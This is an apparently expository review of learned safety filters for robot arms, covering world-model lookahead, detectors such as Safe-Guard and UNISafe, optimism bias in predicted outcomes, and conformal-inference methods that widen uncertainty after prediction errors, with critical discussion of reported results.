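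Classifying recorded windows is easier than preventing accidents, because a robot that retreats has to try again from a new position. Shan and colleagues therefore tested the whole system on four simulated tasks from Safe-Guard's training data, in new scenes, with 400 trials for each version. Safe-Guard reduced the share of trials with a hazard from 27.0% to 10.8%. The monitor modelled on ContactGuard, set to reject the same share of chunks, reduced it to 15.3%.

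In a smaller run, rejecting that many chunks at random lowered the hazard rate only from 21.3% to 18.8% in tidy scenes and from 27.5% to 25.0% in varied ones, while Safe-Guard lowered it to 6.3% and 10.0%. The robot also completed its task slightly more often with Safe-Guard than without it. Even a perfect detector, which rejected exactly the hazardous chunks, left hazards in 2.5% of trials in tidy scenes and 3.8% in varied ones.

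On four tasks that were not in its training data, Safe-Guard reduced hazardous trials from 29.8% to 17.3%, a cut of about 42%, compared with 60% on familiar tasks. Its balanced accuracy fell from 92.1% on the familiar tasks to 75.9% on the new ones, and this drop is probably the better guide to how it would perform in an unfamiliar kitchen.

The researchers also staged three kinds of accident on the real arm, with 20 layouts each. Of the 60 runs, 43 ended in a hazard without any check, 19 with a collision check based on a depth camera, and 6 with Safe-Guard. Two observers counted the hazards from video without knowing which system was running. In 60 runs without obstacles, Safe-Guard raised three false alarms. The test conditions were favorable, since the researchers had first adapted Safe-Guard with 258 windows of data from the same robot, and staged accidents are likely to be more alike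 than real ones. Safe-Guard barely affected performance on five ordinary tasks, where the arm succeeded in 74.0% of trials with it and 75.5% without it.

### What the imagined outcome adds

Safe-Guard could in principle do all this without lookahead, by learning which commands are dangerous in which scenes. Shan and colleagues tested this possibility by retraining it without imagined images.

| Version | Hazardous trials in simulation | Staged hazards on the real arm |
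|---|---|---|
| No check | 27.0% | 43 of 60 |
| Safe-Guard without imagined images | 16.8% | 13 of 60 |
| Full Safe-Guard | 10.8% | 6 of 60 |

Most of the improvement in both tests came without imagined images, but adding them removed more than a third of the remaining hazards in simulation and more than half of those on the real arm.

The images also had to show the action being checked. Compared with the current camera views alone, an imagined outcome of the proposed chunk raised balanced accuracy by 4.8 percentage points, while an imagined outcome of the policy's usual actions raised it by only 1.1. The gain was largest for drops and slips, at 7.9 points, compared with 2.6 for collisions. A collision often follows from where the commands send the arm, but whether a mug will slip depends on factors the commands don't contain.

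Learned prediction improves on a model of the body's shape when the danger is that an object will fall. In simulation, a collision check with exact geometry reduced trials with unwanted contact from 52 to 11 out of 400, but it hardly reduced trials in which an object fell, from 56 to 49. Safe-Guard reduced such trials to 25.

A detector might also score well by learning that some scenes are risky, while making little use of the proposed action. To guard against that shortcut, the 300-question benchmark includes 101 pairs of questions with the same starting state but different proposed actions. A detector that ignored the action would have to give both questions in a pair the same answer. Another test replaced the proposed commands with commands from a different window, and Safe-Guard's balanced accuracy fell by 36.8 points, almost to chance. Replacing the imagined images lowered it by 10.9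 points. Safe-Guard's verdict clearly depends on the action, although picking the safest of several plausible actions is a harder problem.

### How often an alarm is right

On the 1,352 new windows, the version of Safe-Guard that the researchers selected caught 92.5% of hazards and raised false alarms on 8.1% of safe actions. What this means in practice depends on how common hazards are. Suppose that a robot proposes 1,000 chunks and that 40 of them are hazardous. (The 40 is an invented figure.)

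| | Hazardous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 37 | 78 | 115 |
| Allowed | 3 | 882 | 885 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

The check catches 37 hazards, misses 3 and blocks 78 safe chunks. It correctly classifies more than 90% of both hazardous and safe chunks, but only about a third of its alarms are correct because safe chunks far outnumber hazardous ones. In the test set, where 45% of the windows were hazardous, about nine alarms in ten were correct.

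Whether these false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens after each one. If the robot only backs up and tries again, 78 unnecessary retreats are a nuisance, and WAtcher's task success suggests that it handles them well. If each alarm summoned a person, that person would soon stop taking the alarms seriously.

The missed hazards matter more than the false alarms. Checking reduces the share of executed chunks that are hazardous from 4% to about 0.3%. But a chunk lasts about a second, so three missed hazards in 1,000 chunks means three in roughly 17 minutes of movement. In the simulated trials, where Safe-Guard checked the policy's own proposals, it caught fewer hazards (82.0%) and raised fewer false alarms (5.3%). At those rates, it would catch 33 of the 40 hazards, miss 7 and block 51 safe chunks.

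### Judging the outcome in words

Safe-Guard and the latent safety filters learn a fixed definition of a bad outcome. To change it, engineers have to label new examples and retrain part of the system. *From Foresight to Forethought* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) tries to avoid this with FOREWARN, in which a world model predicts outcomes and a vision-language model, which works with both images and text, evaluates them.

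FOREWARN samples 100 plans from the policy and reduces them to six distinct ones. Its world model predicts the latent states that would follow each plan. A vision-language model trained to interpret these states describes each outcome in a sentence, such as "the robot grasps the cup by its handle," and then picks the plan whose outcome best fits the task instruction.

The descriptions were right 82% of the time, averaged over two tasks. Accuracy was only slightly higher, at 85%, when the researchers used recordings of what really happened instead of predictions, so the world model's errors had little effect here. A vision-language model trained to describe the outcome from the current image and the planned commands, without a world model, was right 37% of the time. This gap is some of the clearest evidence that predicting the outcome separately helps.

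On a real arm, FOREWARN raised the success rate from 30% to 80% for picking up a cup, from 20% to 70% for a bag of crisps and from 10% to 70% for moving a fork to a bowl. A simple classifier trained on the same predicted latent states did equally well. Wu and colleagues then changed the instructions, for instance by saying that the cup's handle was covered in oil, which made the usual grip wrong. FOREWARN still succeeded in 60% to 80% of trials, while the classifier fell to between 0% and 20% because it had learned to favour the old grip. With only 20 trials per method, the exact percentages are uncertain, but a gap that large is unlikely to be chance.

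FOREWARN takes 3.7 seconds per decision, of which the world model uses only 0.1 and the rest is spent describing outcomes and choosing an action. *Describe-Then-Act* (Pappa, Romani and colleagues, 2026) cuts the time to 0.26 seconds by leaving out the world model's simulation. Its system, DILLO, predicts a description and a verdict directly from the policy's latent state and the proposed actions. Its verdicts were 91.4% accurate, and it raised task success in simulation by 9.3 percentage points on average. Pappa and colleagues conclude that preventing failures doesn't require generating future images. Shan and colleagues' results suggest otherwise, at least for drops and slips, but the two systems address different problems. DILLO's negative verdicts cover anything that holds up the task, including standing still, whereas Safe-Guard checks only for physical hazards.

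Neither language-based system refuses to act when all its options are bad. FOREWARN still picks the best of its six plans. DILLO checks a handful of proposals and, if it rejects them all, carries one out anyway so that the robot keeps moving. To serve as safety filters, both would need a fallback for such cases.

### Planning within built-in limits

All these systems add a check to a policy that learned to act in some other way. Yann LeCun's 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, instead proposes building the whole machine around prediction. The machine would use a world model to predict where different sequences of actions would lead, then choose the sequence with the lowest value on a cost function. Part of that function can be learned, but its core is built in and cannot change, which is meant to keep the machine from drifting towards bad behaviour.

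This design is appealing for safety because its limits apply to every plan the machine considers, including plans for situations its designers never thought of. A policy that only imitates people has no such protection outside the situations in its training data. But the built-in penalties apply to *predicted* outcomes, so if the world model wrongly predicts that the bowls will stay on the shelf, even a very high penalty for broken bowls will not stop the arm.

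LeCun's paper also promoted a type of world model called a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which predicts future latent states without generating images. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) combined a JEPA with fixed rules. For each of up to 16 proposed actions, the model predicts the latent states over the next two seconds and estimates how far the task will advance and how likely the robot is to collide, get stuck or fail. The system ranks the actions by these estimates. A shield with no learned parts then removes any action that breaks a fixed rule, such as a joint limit, a minimum stopping distance or a ban on collisions with mapped obstacles. The robot carries out the highest-ranked remaining action.

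Unlike LeCun, Zhong and colleagues argue against turning safety into a cost, because a badly wrong estimate can outweigh any finite penalty. In their system, the learned model can reorder the list of permitted actions but cannot add to it.

They also trained the model to be calibrated, so that about 70% of the actions it gives a 70% chance of collision do cause one. Without calibration, it is hard to choose a sensible threshold. Calibration training reduced the average gap between predicted and actual collision rates from 0.14 to 0.04 and hardly changed how well the model separated safe actions from unsafe ones.

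The paper's safety figure is less convincing. Zhong and colleagues report that their model missed 14% of collisions, compared with 21% for a simpler predictor, after they set every detector to catch 90% of collisions on a validation set. But a random detector set that way should also miss about 10% of collisions on new data, and the paper reports that it missed 88%. The detectors' thresholds were therefore probably not equally strict, and some of the improvement may come from a lower threshold. The model also had a higher AUROC, 0.88 compared with 0.83, and this measure does not depend on the threshold because it is the chance that a detector scores a random unsafe case above a random safe one.

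The researchers then ran 600 simulated episodes with each version of the system:

| Version | Task success | Episodes with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 54% | 18% |
| Policy and learned ranking | 59% | 9% |
| Policy and fixed shield | 55% | 4% |
| Policy, ranking and shield | 62% | 3% |

The learned ranking alone halved the number of episodes with a collision, which supports the case for lookahead. The fixed shield prevented more of them, and with the shield in place, the ranking mainly helped the robot finish its task.

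## The case that the check inherits the model's errors silently

Zhong and colleagues' fixed shield blocks a forbidden action even when their world model is wrong about it. The other checks depend on the prediction, so they have no protection against a silent error, which is a wrong prediction that the model gives with no sign of uncertainty.

A single error of this kind can defeat a latent safety filter. In the three-state version of the bag problem, yanking is unsafe because slowing down and tilting, the only actions left afterwards, both lead to a spill. Suppose that nobody ever recorded a tilt in the middle of a yank, and that the model wrongly predicts that tilting returns the bag to the Held state. The value of the Yanked state then becomes

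V(Yanked) = min{+1, max(+1, −1)} = +1

and the filter allows the yank. One imaginary way out is enough to make a doomed state look safe. The fallback goes wrong too, because the safety policy now prefers the tilt.

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a similar case, in which a simulated car had to avoid two danger zones. For one of the zones, the training images never showed the car inside it. When an imagined route entered that zone, the next imagined image showed the car in a different, safe place.

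### One action per scene

The way engineers collect training data makes such errors likely. Most recordings show a person or a policy doing a task properly, so each scene tends to come with only one action, usually a sensible one. Xu and colleagues prove that a model can fit such data perfectly while ignoring the action.

Suppose that the recorded action always follows some rule π, so that in scene x the action is a = π(x). Take any model *f*(x, a) that predicts the outcome from the scene and the action. Now build a second model that fills in the usual action for itself:

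h(x) = *f*(x, π(x))

The second model depends only on the scene, but it makes the same prediction as the first on every recording because the recorded action was always π(x). The training error therefore gives no reason to prefer the model that uses the action.

An invented set of three recordings shows the consequence:

| Scene | Pull | What happens | Model that uses the pull | Model that ignores it |
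|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug alone on the shelf | Fast | Nothing falls | Nothing falls | Nothing falls |
| Mug between two bowls | Slow | Nothing falls | Nothing falls | Nothing falls |
| Mug with a bowl resting on it | Slow | The bowl falls | The bowl falls | The bowl falls |
| *Never recorded:* mug between two bowls | Fast | The bowls fall | The bowls fall | Nothing falls |

Both models are correct on all three recordings, including the accident. They differ only on the fast pull between the bowls, the action a safety check would need to stop.

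With that fast pull added to the recordings, the scene between the bowls appears with two different pulls and opposite outcomes. A model that ignores the pull has to predict the same chance of an accident for both, and its error is lowest when it predicts 50%. Even then, its total error for the pair is 2 log 2, or about 1.39, on the logarithmic scale that Xu and colleagues use. A model that uses the pull can bring that error close to zero.

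The proof shows that a model *can* ignore the action, but not that real networks do. A network that has seen fast pulls in other scenes may correctly predict what a fast pull would do in this one. People also vary their movements, so real recordings rarely follow a strict rule. Experiments are needed to determine whether released world models respond to actions.

### Failed actions that look like successes

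Xu and colleagues tested four released models from two families, Cosmos Policy and Ctrl-World. In the crudest test, they froze recorded commands for a two-armed robot, reversed their order or made both grippers open. The model's predicted success score changed by less than 0.01. Nobody ran the edited commands, so this test shows that the model hardly responded to the edits, but not that its predictions were wrong.

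The main test used LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks, where the researchers could check every outcome. They altered successful demonstrations in one of six ways, such as loosening the grip, letting go too early or tilting the wrist, and varied the strength of each change. When they ran the altered movements in the simulator, 484 failed and 1,196 still succeeded. For each movement, the model received the image from just before the change and the next 16 commands, generated the future that should follow, and scored that future for success.

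About 80% of the failed movements scored above 0.5, which Xu and colleagues count as a prediction of success. Successful movements scored almost the same as failed ones, with an average of 0.605 compared with 0.602. The AUROC was 0.50, the same as guessing.

Their remedy, CureWM, follows from the argument about paired actions. They trained the released model further on its original data plus 242 altered movements that had failed and 580 that had succeeded. For comparison, they gave another copy the same amount of further training on the original data alone.

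| | Original data only | CureWM |
|---|---|---|
| Failures scored as successes | 79.6% | 30.2% |
| Successes scored as failures | 31.0% | 38.0% |
| Average score of failed movements | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Average score of successful movements | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.74 |

This was the best of four training runs. Across all four, the share of failures scored as successes ranged from 30% to 43% and averaged 38%. The short window of 16 commands can't explain most of the original model's misses, because CureWM was given the same 16 commands, though some failures may not have been visible in that window.

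The improvement came with more false alarms, especially for tilted wrists, where the share of successful movements scored as failures rose from 35% to 68%. The result also provides little evidence about unfamiliar scenes, because only 53 of the 484 failures came from demonstrations absent from the original training data. The released model scored 26% of those 53 as successes, a much smaller share than for the other failures, and CureWM lowered this to 11%. The 53 failures came from just three demonstrations, too few to explain why the released model did better on them.

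CureWM's extra training data came from one group of LIBERO tasks, and the benefit carried over only partly to others. The AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.63 on a second group and from 0.47 to 0.59 on a third. On the fourth, LIBERO-10, it stayed close to chance, at 0.49. The models scored only 2.5% of LIBERO-10 failures as successes, but they also scored about 99% of successes as failures. They were useless as a check on these tasks because they predicted failure for nearly everything.

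Protection against unfamiliar *kinds* of failure was uneven too. When Xu and colleagues left weak grips out of the extra training data, the model's predictions about them still became much less optimistic. When they left out tilted wrists, optimism in the predictions about those fell only from 83% to 75% in one set of failures and rose from 58% to 70% in the other.

Adding failures was not enough. The original data already included 300 failed attempts, and repeating them more often during training left optimism at 78%. Xu and colleagues then collected new failures by running the policy, and trained one model on 140 of these and another on 140 altered demonstrations that had failed. On average, the first model scored successful movements 0.014 higher than failed ones, and the second scored them 0.124 higher. The second model's larger gap fits the argument about paired actions, since an altered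 demonstration begins the same way as one that succeeded. However, the two sets also contained different types of failure, and the test consisted of altered demonstrations, which favoured the second model.

The researchers repeated the experiment with a real Franka arm that picked up a cup and put it down elsewhere. They compared the model's predicted image with photographs of the real success and the real failure, and counted a prediction as optimistic if it was closer to the success. After further training on successful demonstrations alone, the model made optimistic predictions for 27 of 30 failures. With CureWM, this fell to 10 of 30, and the AUROC rose from 0.67 to 0.90.

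The automatic measure may exaggerate the problem. Three people outside the research team judged predictions for 15 of the failures without knowing which model had produced them. They saw a success in 8 of the 15 before the repair and in none afterwards, whereas the automatic measure had counted 13 and 6. Both methods show fewer false successes after the repair, but the experiment covers one arm and a small number of movements, and repairing the model for cups did not clearly help it with cubes.

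Training on failures can also harm a network that both predicts and acts, such as Cosmos Policy. On another simulated benchmark, 5,000 steps of training with failed grasps reduced the robot's success at opening drawers from 28 of 30 attempts to 17. Longer training brought it back up to 26.

Many of these task failures, such as failing to lift a cup, would damage nothing. But weak grips and early releases also cause robots to drop things, and a check that wrongly predicts the cup will stay in the gripper would let those movements through.

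### Optimism and accuracy in other models

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, call the tendency to predict success for actions that fail *optimism bias*. They define it as a probability:

optimism bias = P(predicted video shows success | the action really fails)

A model trained on robot datasets that consist mostly of successes may learn to predict a good outcome from the first image alone, with the commands changing that prediction only slightly.

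One study tested 12 versions of world models and scored each on how often it predicted failure when an action would fail, with 100 meaning no optimism bias. The scores ranged from 12.8 to 87.2. The six versions that took motor commands as input, as a safety check would need, scored between 12.8 and 48.7. The other six received written instructions that described the failure, which probably gave away much of the answer.

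The most informative comparison involves DreamDojo, a robot world model that comes in two sizes. Some versions had extra training on recordings of a humanoid robot, most of which show it succeeding at its task.

| Model | Normal tasks completed in the prediction | Failures kept as failures |
|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo, 2 billion parameters | 14.0 | 48.7 |
| The same, with extra training | 92.0 | 23.1 |
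| DreamDojo, 14 billion parameters | 18.0 | 12.8 |
| The same, with extra training | 92.0 | 12.8 |

The extra training made both models far better at predicting tasks that go well, but it made the smaller model worse at predicting failures and left the larger one as poor at it as before. Using a larger model did not help either.

The exact scores may be unreliable. Yang and colleagues assumed that their altered actions would fail and did not run them. Xu and colleagues borrowed the six kinds of alteration and found that many of the altered movements still succeeded. Overshooting the object, even at full strength, caused a failure in only 8 of 56 runs. So some predictions that *MiraBench* counts as optimistic may have been right. The two columns also seem to use different standards of success, since the larger DreamDojo completed few normal tasks but also preserved few failures.

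*WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen et al., 2026) compared world models' predictions with recordings of real events. Robots and people repeatedly picked fruit, hung towels, poured water and pulled drawers in episodes of about two minutes, and around 40% of the attempts failed. Each world model generated a video from the first image and the full series of recorded movements. A vision-language model then checked the end of each attempt in the generated video against statements about the real outcome, such as whether the gripper was holding the cup.

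The best model on the main robot was GE-Sim 2.0. Over full episodes, it scored 97.0 out of 100 for placing the arm correctly in all three camera views, 73.5 for keeping the arm and the objects where they really were, and 60.3 for the physical outcome. The last score means that about two in five statements about the outcome were false in the predicted video. The first two measure position on their own scales, so the gaps between the three scores have no exact meaning.

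A model can also be worse than another at following the arm but no worse at predicting outcomes. On movements produced by a policy instead of a person, the model IRASim scored 51.6 for position, while GE-Sim 2.0 scored 78.7. For outcomes, IRASim scored 62.2 and GE-Sim 2.0 scored 57.0, a difference well within the margin of error. An engineer who saw the arm follow the right path in the video would therefore learn little about whether the model had the fruit in the right place.

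All seven models had lower overall scores for full episodes than for the first 30 seconds. GE-Sim 2.0's score fell from 73.9 to 63.3, and Cosmos 3's from 54.0 to 26.6. WAtcher predicts only about a second ahead, so it avoids most of this decline, but it misses dangers that take longer to develop. Around 20% of the attempts in the main robot's training recordings were failures, so including failures does not by itself make the predictions accurate.

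### Treating disagreement as danger

The obvious reply is to measure the model's uncertainty and have the robot hold back when that uncertainty is high. Seo and colleagues built a latent safety filter, UNISafe, on this principle. It measures uncertainty by ensemble disagreement, the spread among the predictions of several separately trained models.

UNISafe adds a group of small networks to the world model, five in the robot arm experiments. Each network starts from different random settings and learns from the same recordings to predict the next latent state from the current one and the action. Training makes their predictions similar where recordings are plentiful, but the predictions tend to differ where there are no recordings to learn from.

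Each network predicts a range of possible next states, and UNISafe compares these ranges with a formula:

u = H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction)

H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a prediction is. Suppose a block could topple left or right purely by chance. If all five networks predict an even split, the average prediction is the same as each individual one, and u is zero. The outcome is still uncertain, but more data would not change that. If some networks put nearly all the probability on left and others on right, the average is much more spread out than any single prediction, and u is large, reflecting uncertainty that comes from a lack of data.

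Seo and colleagues then count an unfamiliar step as a failure. They replace the classifier's number ℓ(z) with

min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

where ε is the highest acceptable disagreement and κ is a positive constant. If u exceeds ε, the result is negative, as it would be for a spill. The rest of the reachability calculation stays the same, so the filter also steers away from states that would force the robot into unfamiliar territory. In the bag example, the imaginary escape by tilting would no longer count as an escape, provided that the networks disagreed about it.

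The main simulation was a small version of Jenga in which a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. Each filter was tested from 1,000 random starting positions.

| Filter | Failed | Ran out of time | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Ordinary latent safety filter | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 20% | 8% | 38% |
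| UNISafe with a simpler measure of spread | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe had a third fewer failures than the ordinary filter, but it intervened about five times as often. The simpler measure, which did not separate chance from lack of data, left more than a quarter of the runs unfinished. The researchers also used a real robot arm to replay 50 movements that had toppled a Jenga tower, and the tower fell less often with UNISafe than with the ordinary filter. They added a rule that the robot stops and waits for a person if even the fallback produces high disagreement.

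A 20% failure rate means the disagreement between networks missed many errors. Seo and colleagues set ε by conformal calibration on familiar recordings, which limits how often the filter mistakes a familiar step for an unfamiliar one, but not the reverse. They also acknowledge that a model can be wrong in familiar situations, and that a separate group of networks may not reflect the world model's uncertainty. All five networks learn from the same recordings and latent states, so they may agree only because they share a bias.

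### When the predictors agree on the wrong future

In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found a further problem with disagreement. They studied the type of world model that UNISafe uses, in four simulated tasks such as making a two-legged figure run. They had the model predict 50 steps ahead, ran the same actions in the simulator, and compared the predicted body positions with the simulator's. They used five extra networks to measure disagreement.

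When the model started from a familiar state, its error grew with each step while disagreement stayed low. From an unfamiliar state, disagreement was high at first but soon dropped to the same low level, although the predicted body was still far from the real one.

Berger and colleagues' explanation is that imagined futures drift towards states that are common in the training data. Suppose a robot jerks a mug, and the imagined mug ends up standing still on the shelf. The networks were trained on many examples of mugs standing on shelves, so their predictions of the next step agree. Their agreement is justified for that step, but it doesn't show whether the mug would really end up on the shelf. As in anosognosia, the predicted movement is treated as the real one, but in lookahead there is no observation yet to contradict it.

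The drift also led the model to overestimate the rewards that its imagined actions would earn, probably because its training data mostly showed a figure running well. A safety filter's predictions might also be too favourable if most of its recordings showed tasks going smoothly.

A self-model that predicts joint positions directly may not have this fault. Berger and colleagues looked at such a model of a running figure. From an unfamiliar start, its predictions became unstable, but its disagreement stayed high, so the error was visible. They suspect the fault comes from how the image-based model compresses a scene. If so, a better measure of uncertainty would not fix it.

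The objection applies less to UNISafe's check before each action than to its training. The check uses disagreement about the next step only, and disagreement remained informative for single steps. A sudden jump such as the teleporting car could therefore still raise the alarm when it happens. But UNISafe learned its values and its fallback from imagined sequences of up to 30 steps, where slow drift could go unnoticed. Nobody has shown how much this matters for a robot handling objects, since the four tasks involved only a body moving by itself. The evidence for the drift also comes partly from plots that reduce the latent states to two dimensions, and Berger and colleagues call it an observation rather than a definitive finding.

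### What the encoder leaves out

An error can also arise before the model predicts anything. The encoder, the part of a world model that turns images into latent states, may give a safe scene and an unsafe one nearly the same latent state, as happened with the block in Mootz and colleagues' maze.

The typical distance between the codes of two matched scenes, one safe and one hazardous, was about one hundred-thousandth of the distance between the codes of unrelated scenes. The training probably explains this. The encoder learned by predicting its own next code and by working out which pushes had moved the ball. The ball's position and speed are enough for most of that, and the encoder never had to redraw the image, which would have required it to encode the block.

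No later component can recover information that is missing from the code. If two scenes have the same code, anything computed from that code and a given action will be the same for both, including a classifier's output, a safety value and the disagreement within an ensemble. For example, if the code omits the block, all five networks in an ensemble will predict that the ball rolls through an empty corridor.

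No two codes in the data are exactly equal, so Mootz and colleagues measured the problem by sorting similar codes and actions into cells. If a cell contains nine safe pushes and one hazardous push, a filter that makes one decision per cell can refuse the hazardous push only by refusing all ten. The *overlap* is the share of safe pushes in cells that also contain a hazardous one. It was 96–97% for the ordinary world model and 44–46% for an encoder trained only on safety labels. The filter on the ordinary model refused far fewer safe pushes than the model's overlap suggests, because the cells are coarse and a trained classifier can distinguish between pushes in the same cell.

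| Where the filter gets its code | Matched scenes told apart | All hazards accepted | Hazards from the block accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0% | 1.8% | 15.3% |
| World model also trained on safety labels | 10% | 2.1% | 11.6% |
| Separate encoder trained only on safety labels | 86% | 2.1% | 2.9% |

The last two columns show how easily the error can go unnoticed. An engineer who looked only at the overall rate would have found nothing wrong with any of the three filters. Most hazards in the maze evidently involved the walls, which the filter could infer from the ball's position. But the filter on the ordinary world model let through more than one in seven of the hazards that the block caused.

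The separate encoder largely fixes the problem in this maze, but it requires a second network and a set of labelled accidents. It can recover only what the camera shows, so if a mug hides the crack in a bowl, both encoders miss it.

### More data as the answer

Hansen and Wang (2026) are more hopeful. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, they argue that world models go wrong mainly in combinations of situation and action that the training data barely covers. If so, engineers can find the gaps and fill them.

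Hansen and Wang trained a world model with 350 million parameters on 427 hours of data from 210 simulated tasks. They found three kinds of hallucination, each tied to a different stage of the model: perceptual errors, predictions that diverge from the true scene, and "action-marginalized" predictions. The last term seems to mean forecasts that average over possible actions instead of following the one given, much like the model in Xu and colleagues' proof. Hansen and Wang developed three signals that accurately predicted where the model would fail. They used these signals to choose what new data to collect, and adapted the model to new environments with as few as 50 recorded runs.

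Xu and colleagues' results support part of this. Training on a few hundred well-chosen failures enabled a model that could not distinguish success from failure to do so often. *Beyond the Happy Path* (2026) takes a similar approach, training a world model on both successes and simulated failures. The case for prevention is therefore good where engineers know which actions to try and can try them safely.

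The failure in Mootz and colleagues' maze is harder to explain as a shortage of data, because they placed the block at random in each of 3,000 episodes and about 17% of the recorded actions were hazards. The encoder still dropped the block. A different design might have kept it. Hansen and Wang's *MMBench2 World Model Checkpoints* describes their model, which first learns to compress and reconstruct video, a task that penalizes losing anything visible. They freeze that part before the model learns to predict, so later training can't recover anything the first stage loses.

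Filling the gaps is also harder for safety than for most other purposes, because the missing recordings are often of accidents. A robot can practise dropping a plastic cup but not cutting a person's hand, and a simulator can supply examples of that injury only if its designers thought to include it and got the physics right. For accidents nobody anticipated, the robot would have to rely on a warning signal while it works, but disagreement and the latent state can both fail to provide one before the action begins.

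## The case for trusting measured prediction error

Once a robot starts moving, it can measure how wrong its latest predictions were. This is the closest robotic counterpart of sensory prediction error. On this view, the robot should become cautious when that error is large, even if its model was confident.

Chen and colleagues' robot arm detected its own damage by comparing its predicted shape with its real one. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists several newer systems that compare the whole predicted scene with the observed one while the robot works, including one for surgical robots and one that uses the observed state to correct the predictor. Cao and Bansal build a safety filter around this comparison.

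### How an error makes the filter stricter

Their starting point is an ordinary latent safety filter, whose value function V is low when a failure is close to unavoidable. At each step, the new filter does the following:

1. An encoder turns the latest camera images into a latent state z. The filter measures the distance between z and ẑ, the latent state that the world model had predicted for this moment. That distance is the prediction error.
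2. The filter adds the error to a list of past errors and chooses a radius that would have covered most of them.
3. The world model predicts the latent state that will follow the policy's proposed action.
4. The filter searches all the latent states within the radius of that prediction, called the uncertainty set, for the one with the lowest V.
5. If that lowest value is at or below a threshold, a safety policy takes over. Otherwise the robot carries out the proposed action.

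Suppose the threshold is 0.15, and V is 0.6 at the predicted state and falls by 0.4 for each unit of distance towards the nearest danger (the 0.6 and 0.4 are invented). With a radius of 0.5, the worst value in the set is 0.4, so the filter allows the action. If recent errors raise the radius to 1.5, the worst value falls to 0 and the filter blocks the same action, although the prediction has not changed.

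A large prediction error triggers the filter only when danger is nearby. If a mug is lighter than predicted but stands alone on the shelf, even a wide uncertainty set may contain no state with a low value.

### Choosing the radius

The radius comes from adaptive conformal inference, a method that Gibbs and Candès published in 2021. Ordinary conformal calibration loses its guarantee if conditions change after engineers set the threshold, so the adaptive version keeps adjusting as new errors arrive:

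new level = old level + step × (target − miss)

Here *miss* is 1 if the latest error was larger than the radius and 0 if it was not. The *target* is the share of misses the engineer will accept, and the *step* controls how fast the level moves. The next radius is roughly the (1 − level) quantile of the past errors, so a level of 0.2 gives a radius that covers about 80% of them. Cao and Bansal use a target of 0.2 and a step of 0.05. Starting from a level of 0.2, one update gives:

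| Latest error | Calculation | New level | Share of past errors the next radius covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the radius (miss) | 0.2 + 0.05 × (0.2 − 1) | 0.16 | About 84% |
| Inside the radius (hit) | 0.2 + 0.05 × (0.2 − 0) | 0.21 | About 79% |

A miss lowers the level by 0.04 and a hit raises it by 0.01, so four hits cancel one miss. The level stays steady only if about one step in five is a miss, which is the target rate. After five misses in a row, the level reaches zero and the radius jumps to its maximum. The real arm in Cao and Bansal's experiments ran at 15 steps per second, so this would take a third of a second.

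The search radius has a maximum because most points far from the prediction do not correspond to any physical scene, and an unlimited search would find a disaster for every action. Cao and Bansal set this maximum from the prediction errors in a separate set of recordings. The filter uses the maximum radius at the start of a run, when it has no errors to learn from.

Noisy feedback made Preston and Newport's participants more willing to accept a mismatch. With Cao and Bansal's filter, it instead makes the robot more cautious, because recent large errors widen the filter's search for danger.

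### The slippery car

The clearest demonstration uses a simulated car that must steer around an obstacle. Cao and Bansal trained its world model on 1,500 drives over normal ground, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. When the car entered the zone, the prediction error rose sharply, the uncertainty set grew, and the filter steered the car away in time. The car hit the obstacle with every other filter they tested.

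One of those was UNISafe, the filter that treats ensemble disagreement as danger. Its disagreement stayed below the alarm threshold until the collision, and a map of disagreement across the whole area showed no difference between the slippery zone and the surrounding ground. The networks compute their disagreement only from the car's current state and the chosen action. Both were ordinary, so the disagreement didn't reflect the unusual result.

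Another was ACoFi, which also uses adaptive conformal inference but measures a different error. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, introduced it to replace the fixed threshold of a latent safety filter. Before each action, the filter estimates how safe the action is. After the next observation, it computes an updated estimate and scores the difference:

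score = max{estimated safety − updated safety, 0}

If the robot is repeatedly less safe than the filter predicted, the scores rise and the filter requires a larger safety margin. Prediction errors that leave the robot as safe as predicted, or safer, count as zero.

ACoFi's score compares two estimates from the same learned value function, and it uses the new camera image only to produce the second. The score therefore measures only whether the value function's estimates are consistent with each other. In the slippery zone, it stayed at zero for several steps because the updated estimate was at least as high as the first. The value function had learned from a world model in which cars never moved that fast, so it did not rate the car's new position as more dangerous.

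Huriot and colleagues' results have a related weakness, because the learned value function also decided which steps counted as unsafe. Dangers that it misjudged would not appear in the figures. With randomly disturbed steering, ACoFi cut unsafe steps from 4.8 to 1.7 in runs of about 600 steps, compared with a fixed threshold. In a harder driving simulation, it cut them from 140 to 36 in 1,000 steps at the same target of 0.2, and the car reached about as many goals.

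### A vase and a tomato

Cao and Bansal next tested the filters on a simulated arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. The world model had learned from 3,000 recordings, 1,286 of them failures, and still made mistakes. In one run, the ordinary latent safety filter intervened only after the vase had tilted too far to recover. The new filter intervened earlier. The researchers converted the worst state in its uncertainty set back into an image, which showed the vase falling.

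Under normal conditions, the new filter had the fewest failures and a similar success rate to the others. The researchers then made the predictions worse, either by changing the length of time each predicted step covered or by giving the model camera images up to four steps old. The new filter then had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than the ordinary filter or ACoFi. UNISafe had even fewer failures, but often because the arm stalled. Its networks' predictions differed so much in this more complicated scene that the safety policy kept taking over. The new filter also left more runs unfinished than under normal conditions, since the ordinary policy had never learned to resume a task after an interruption.

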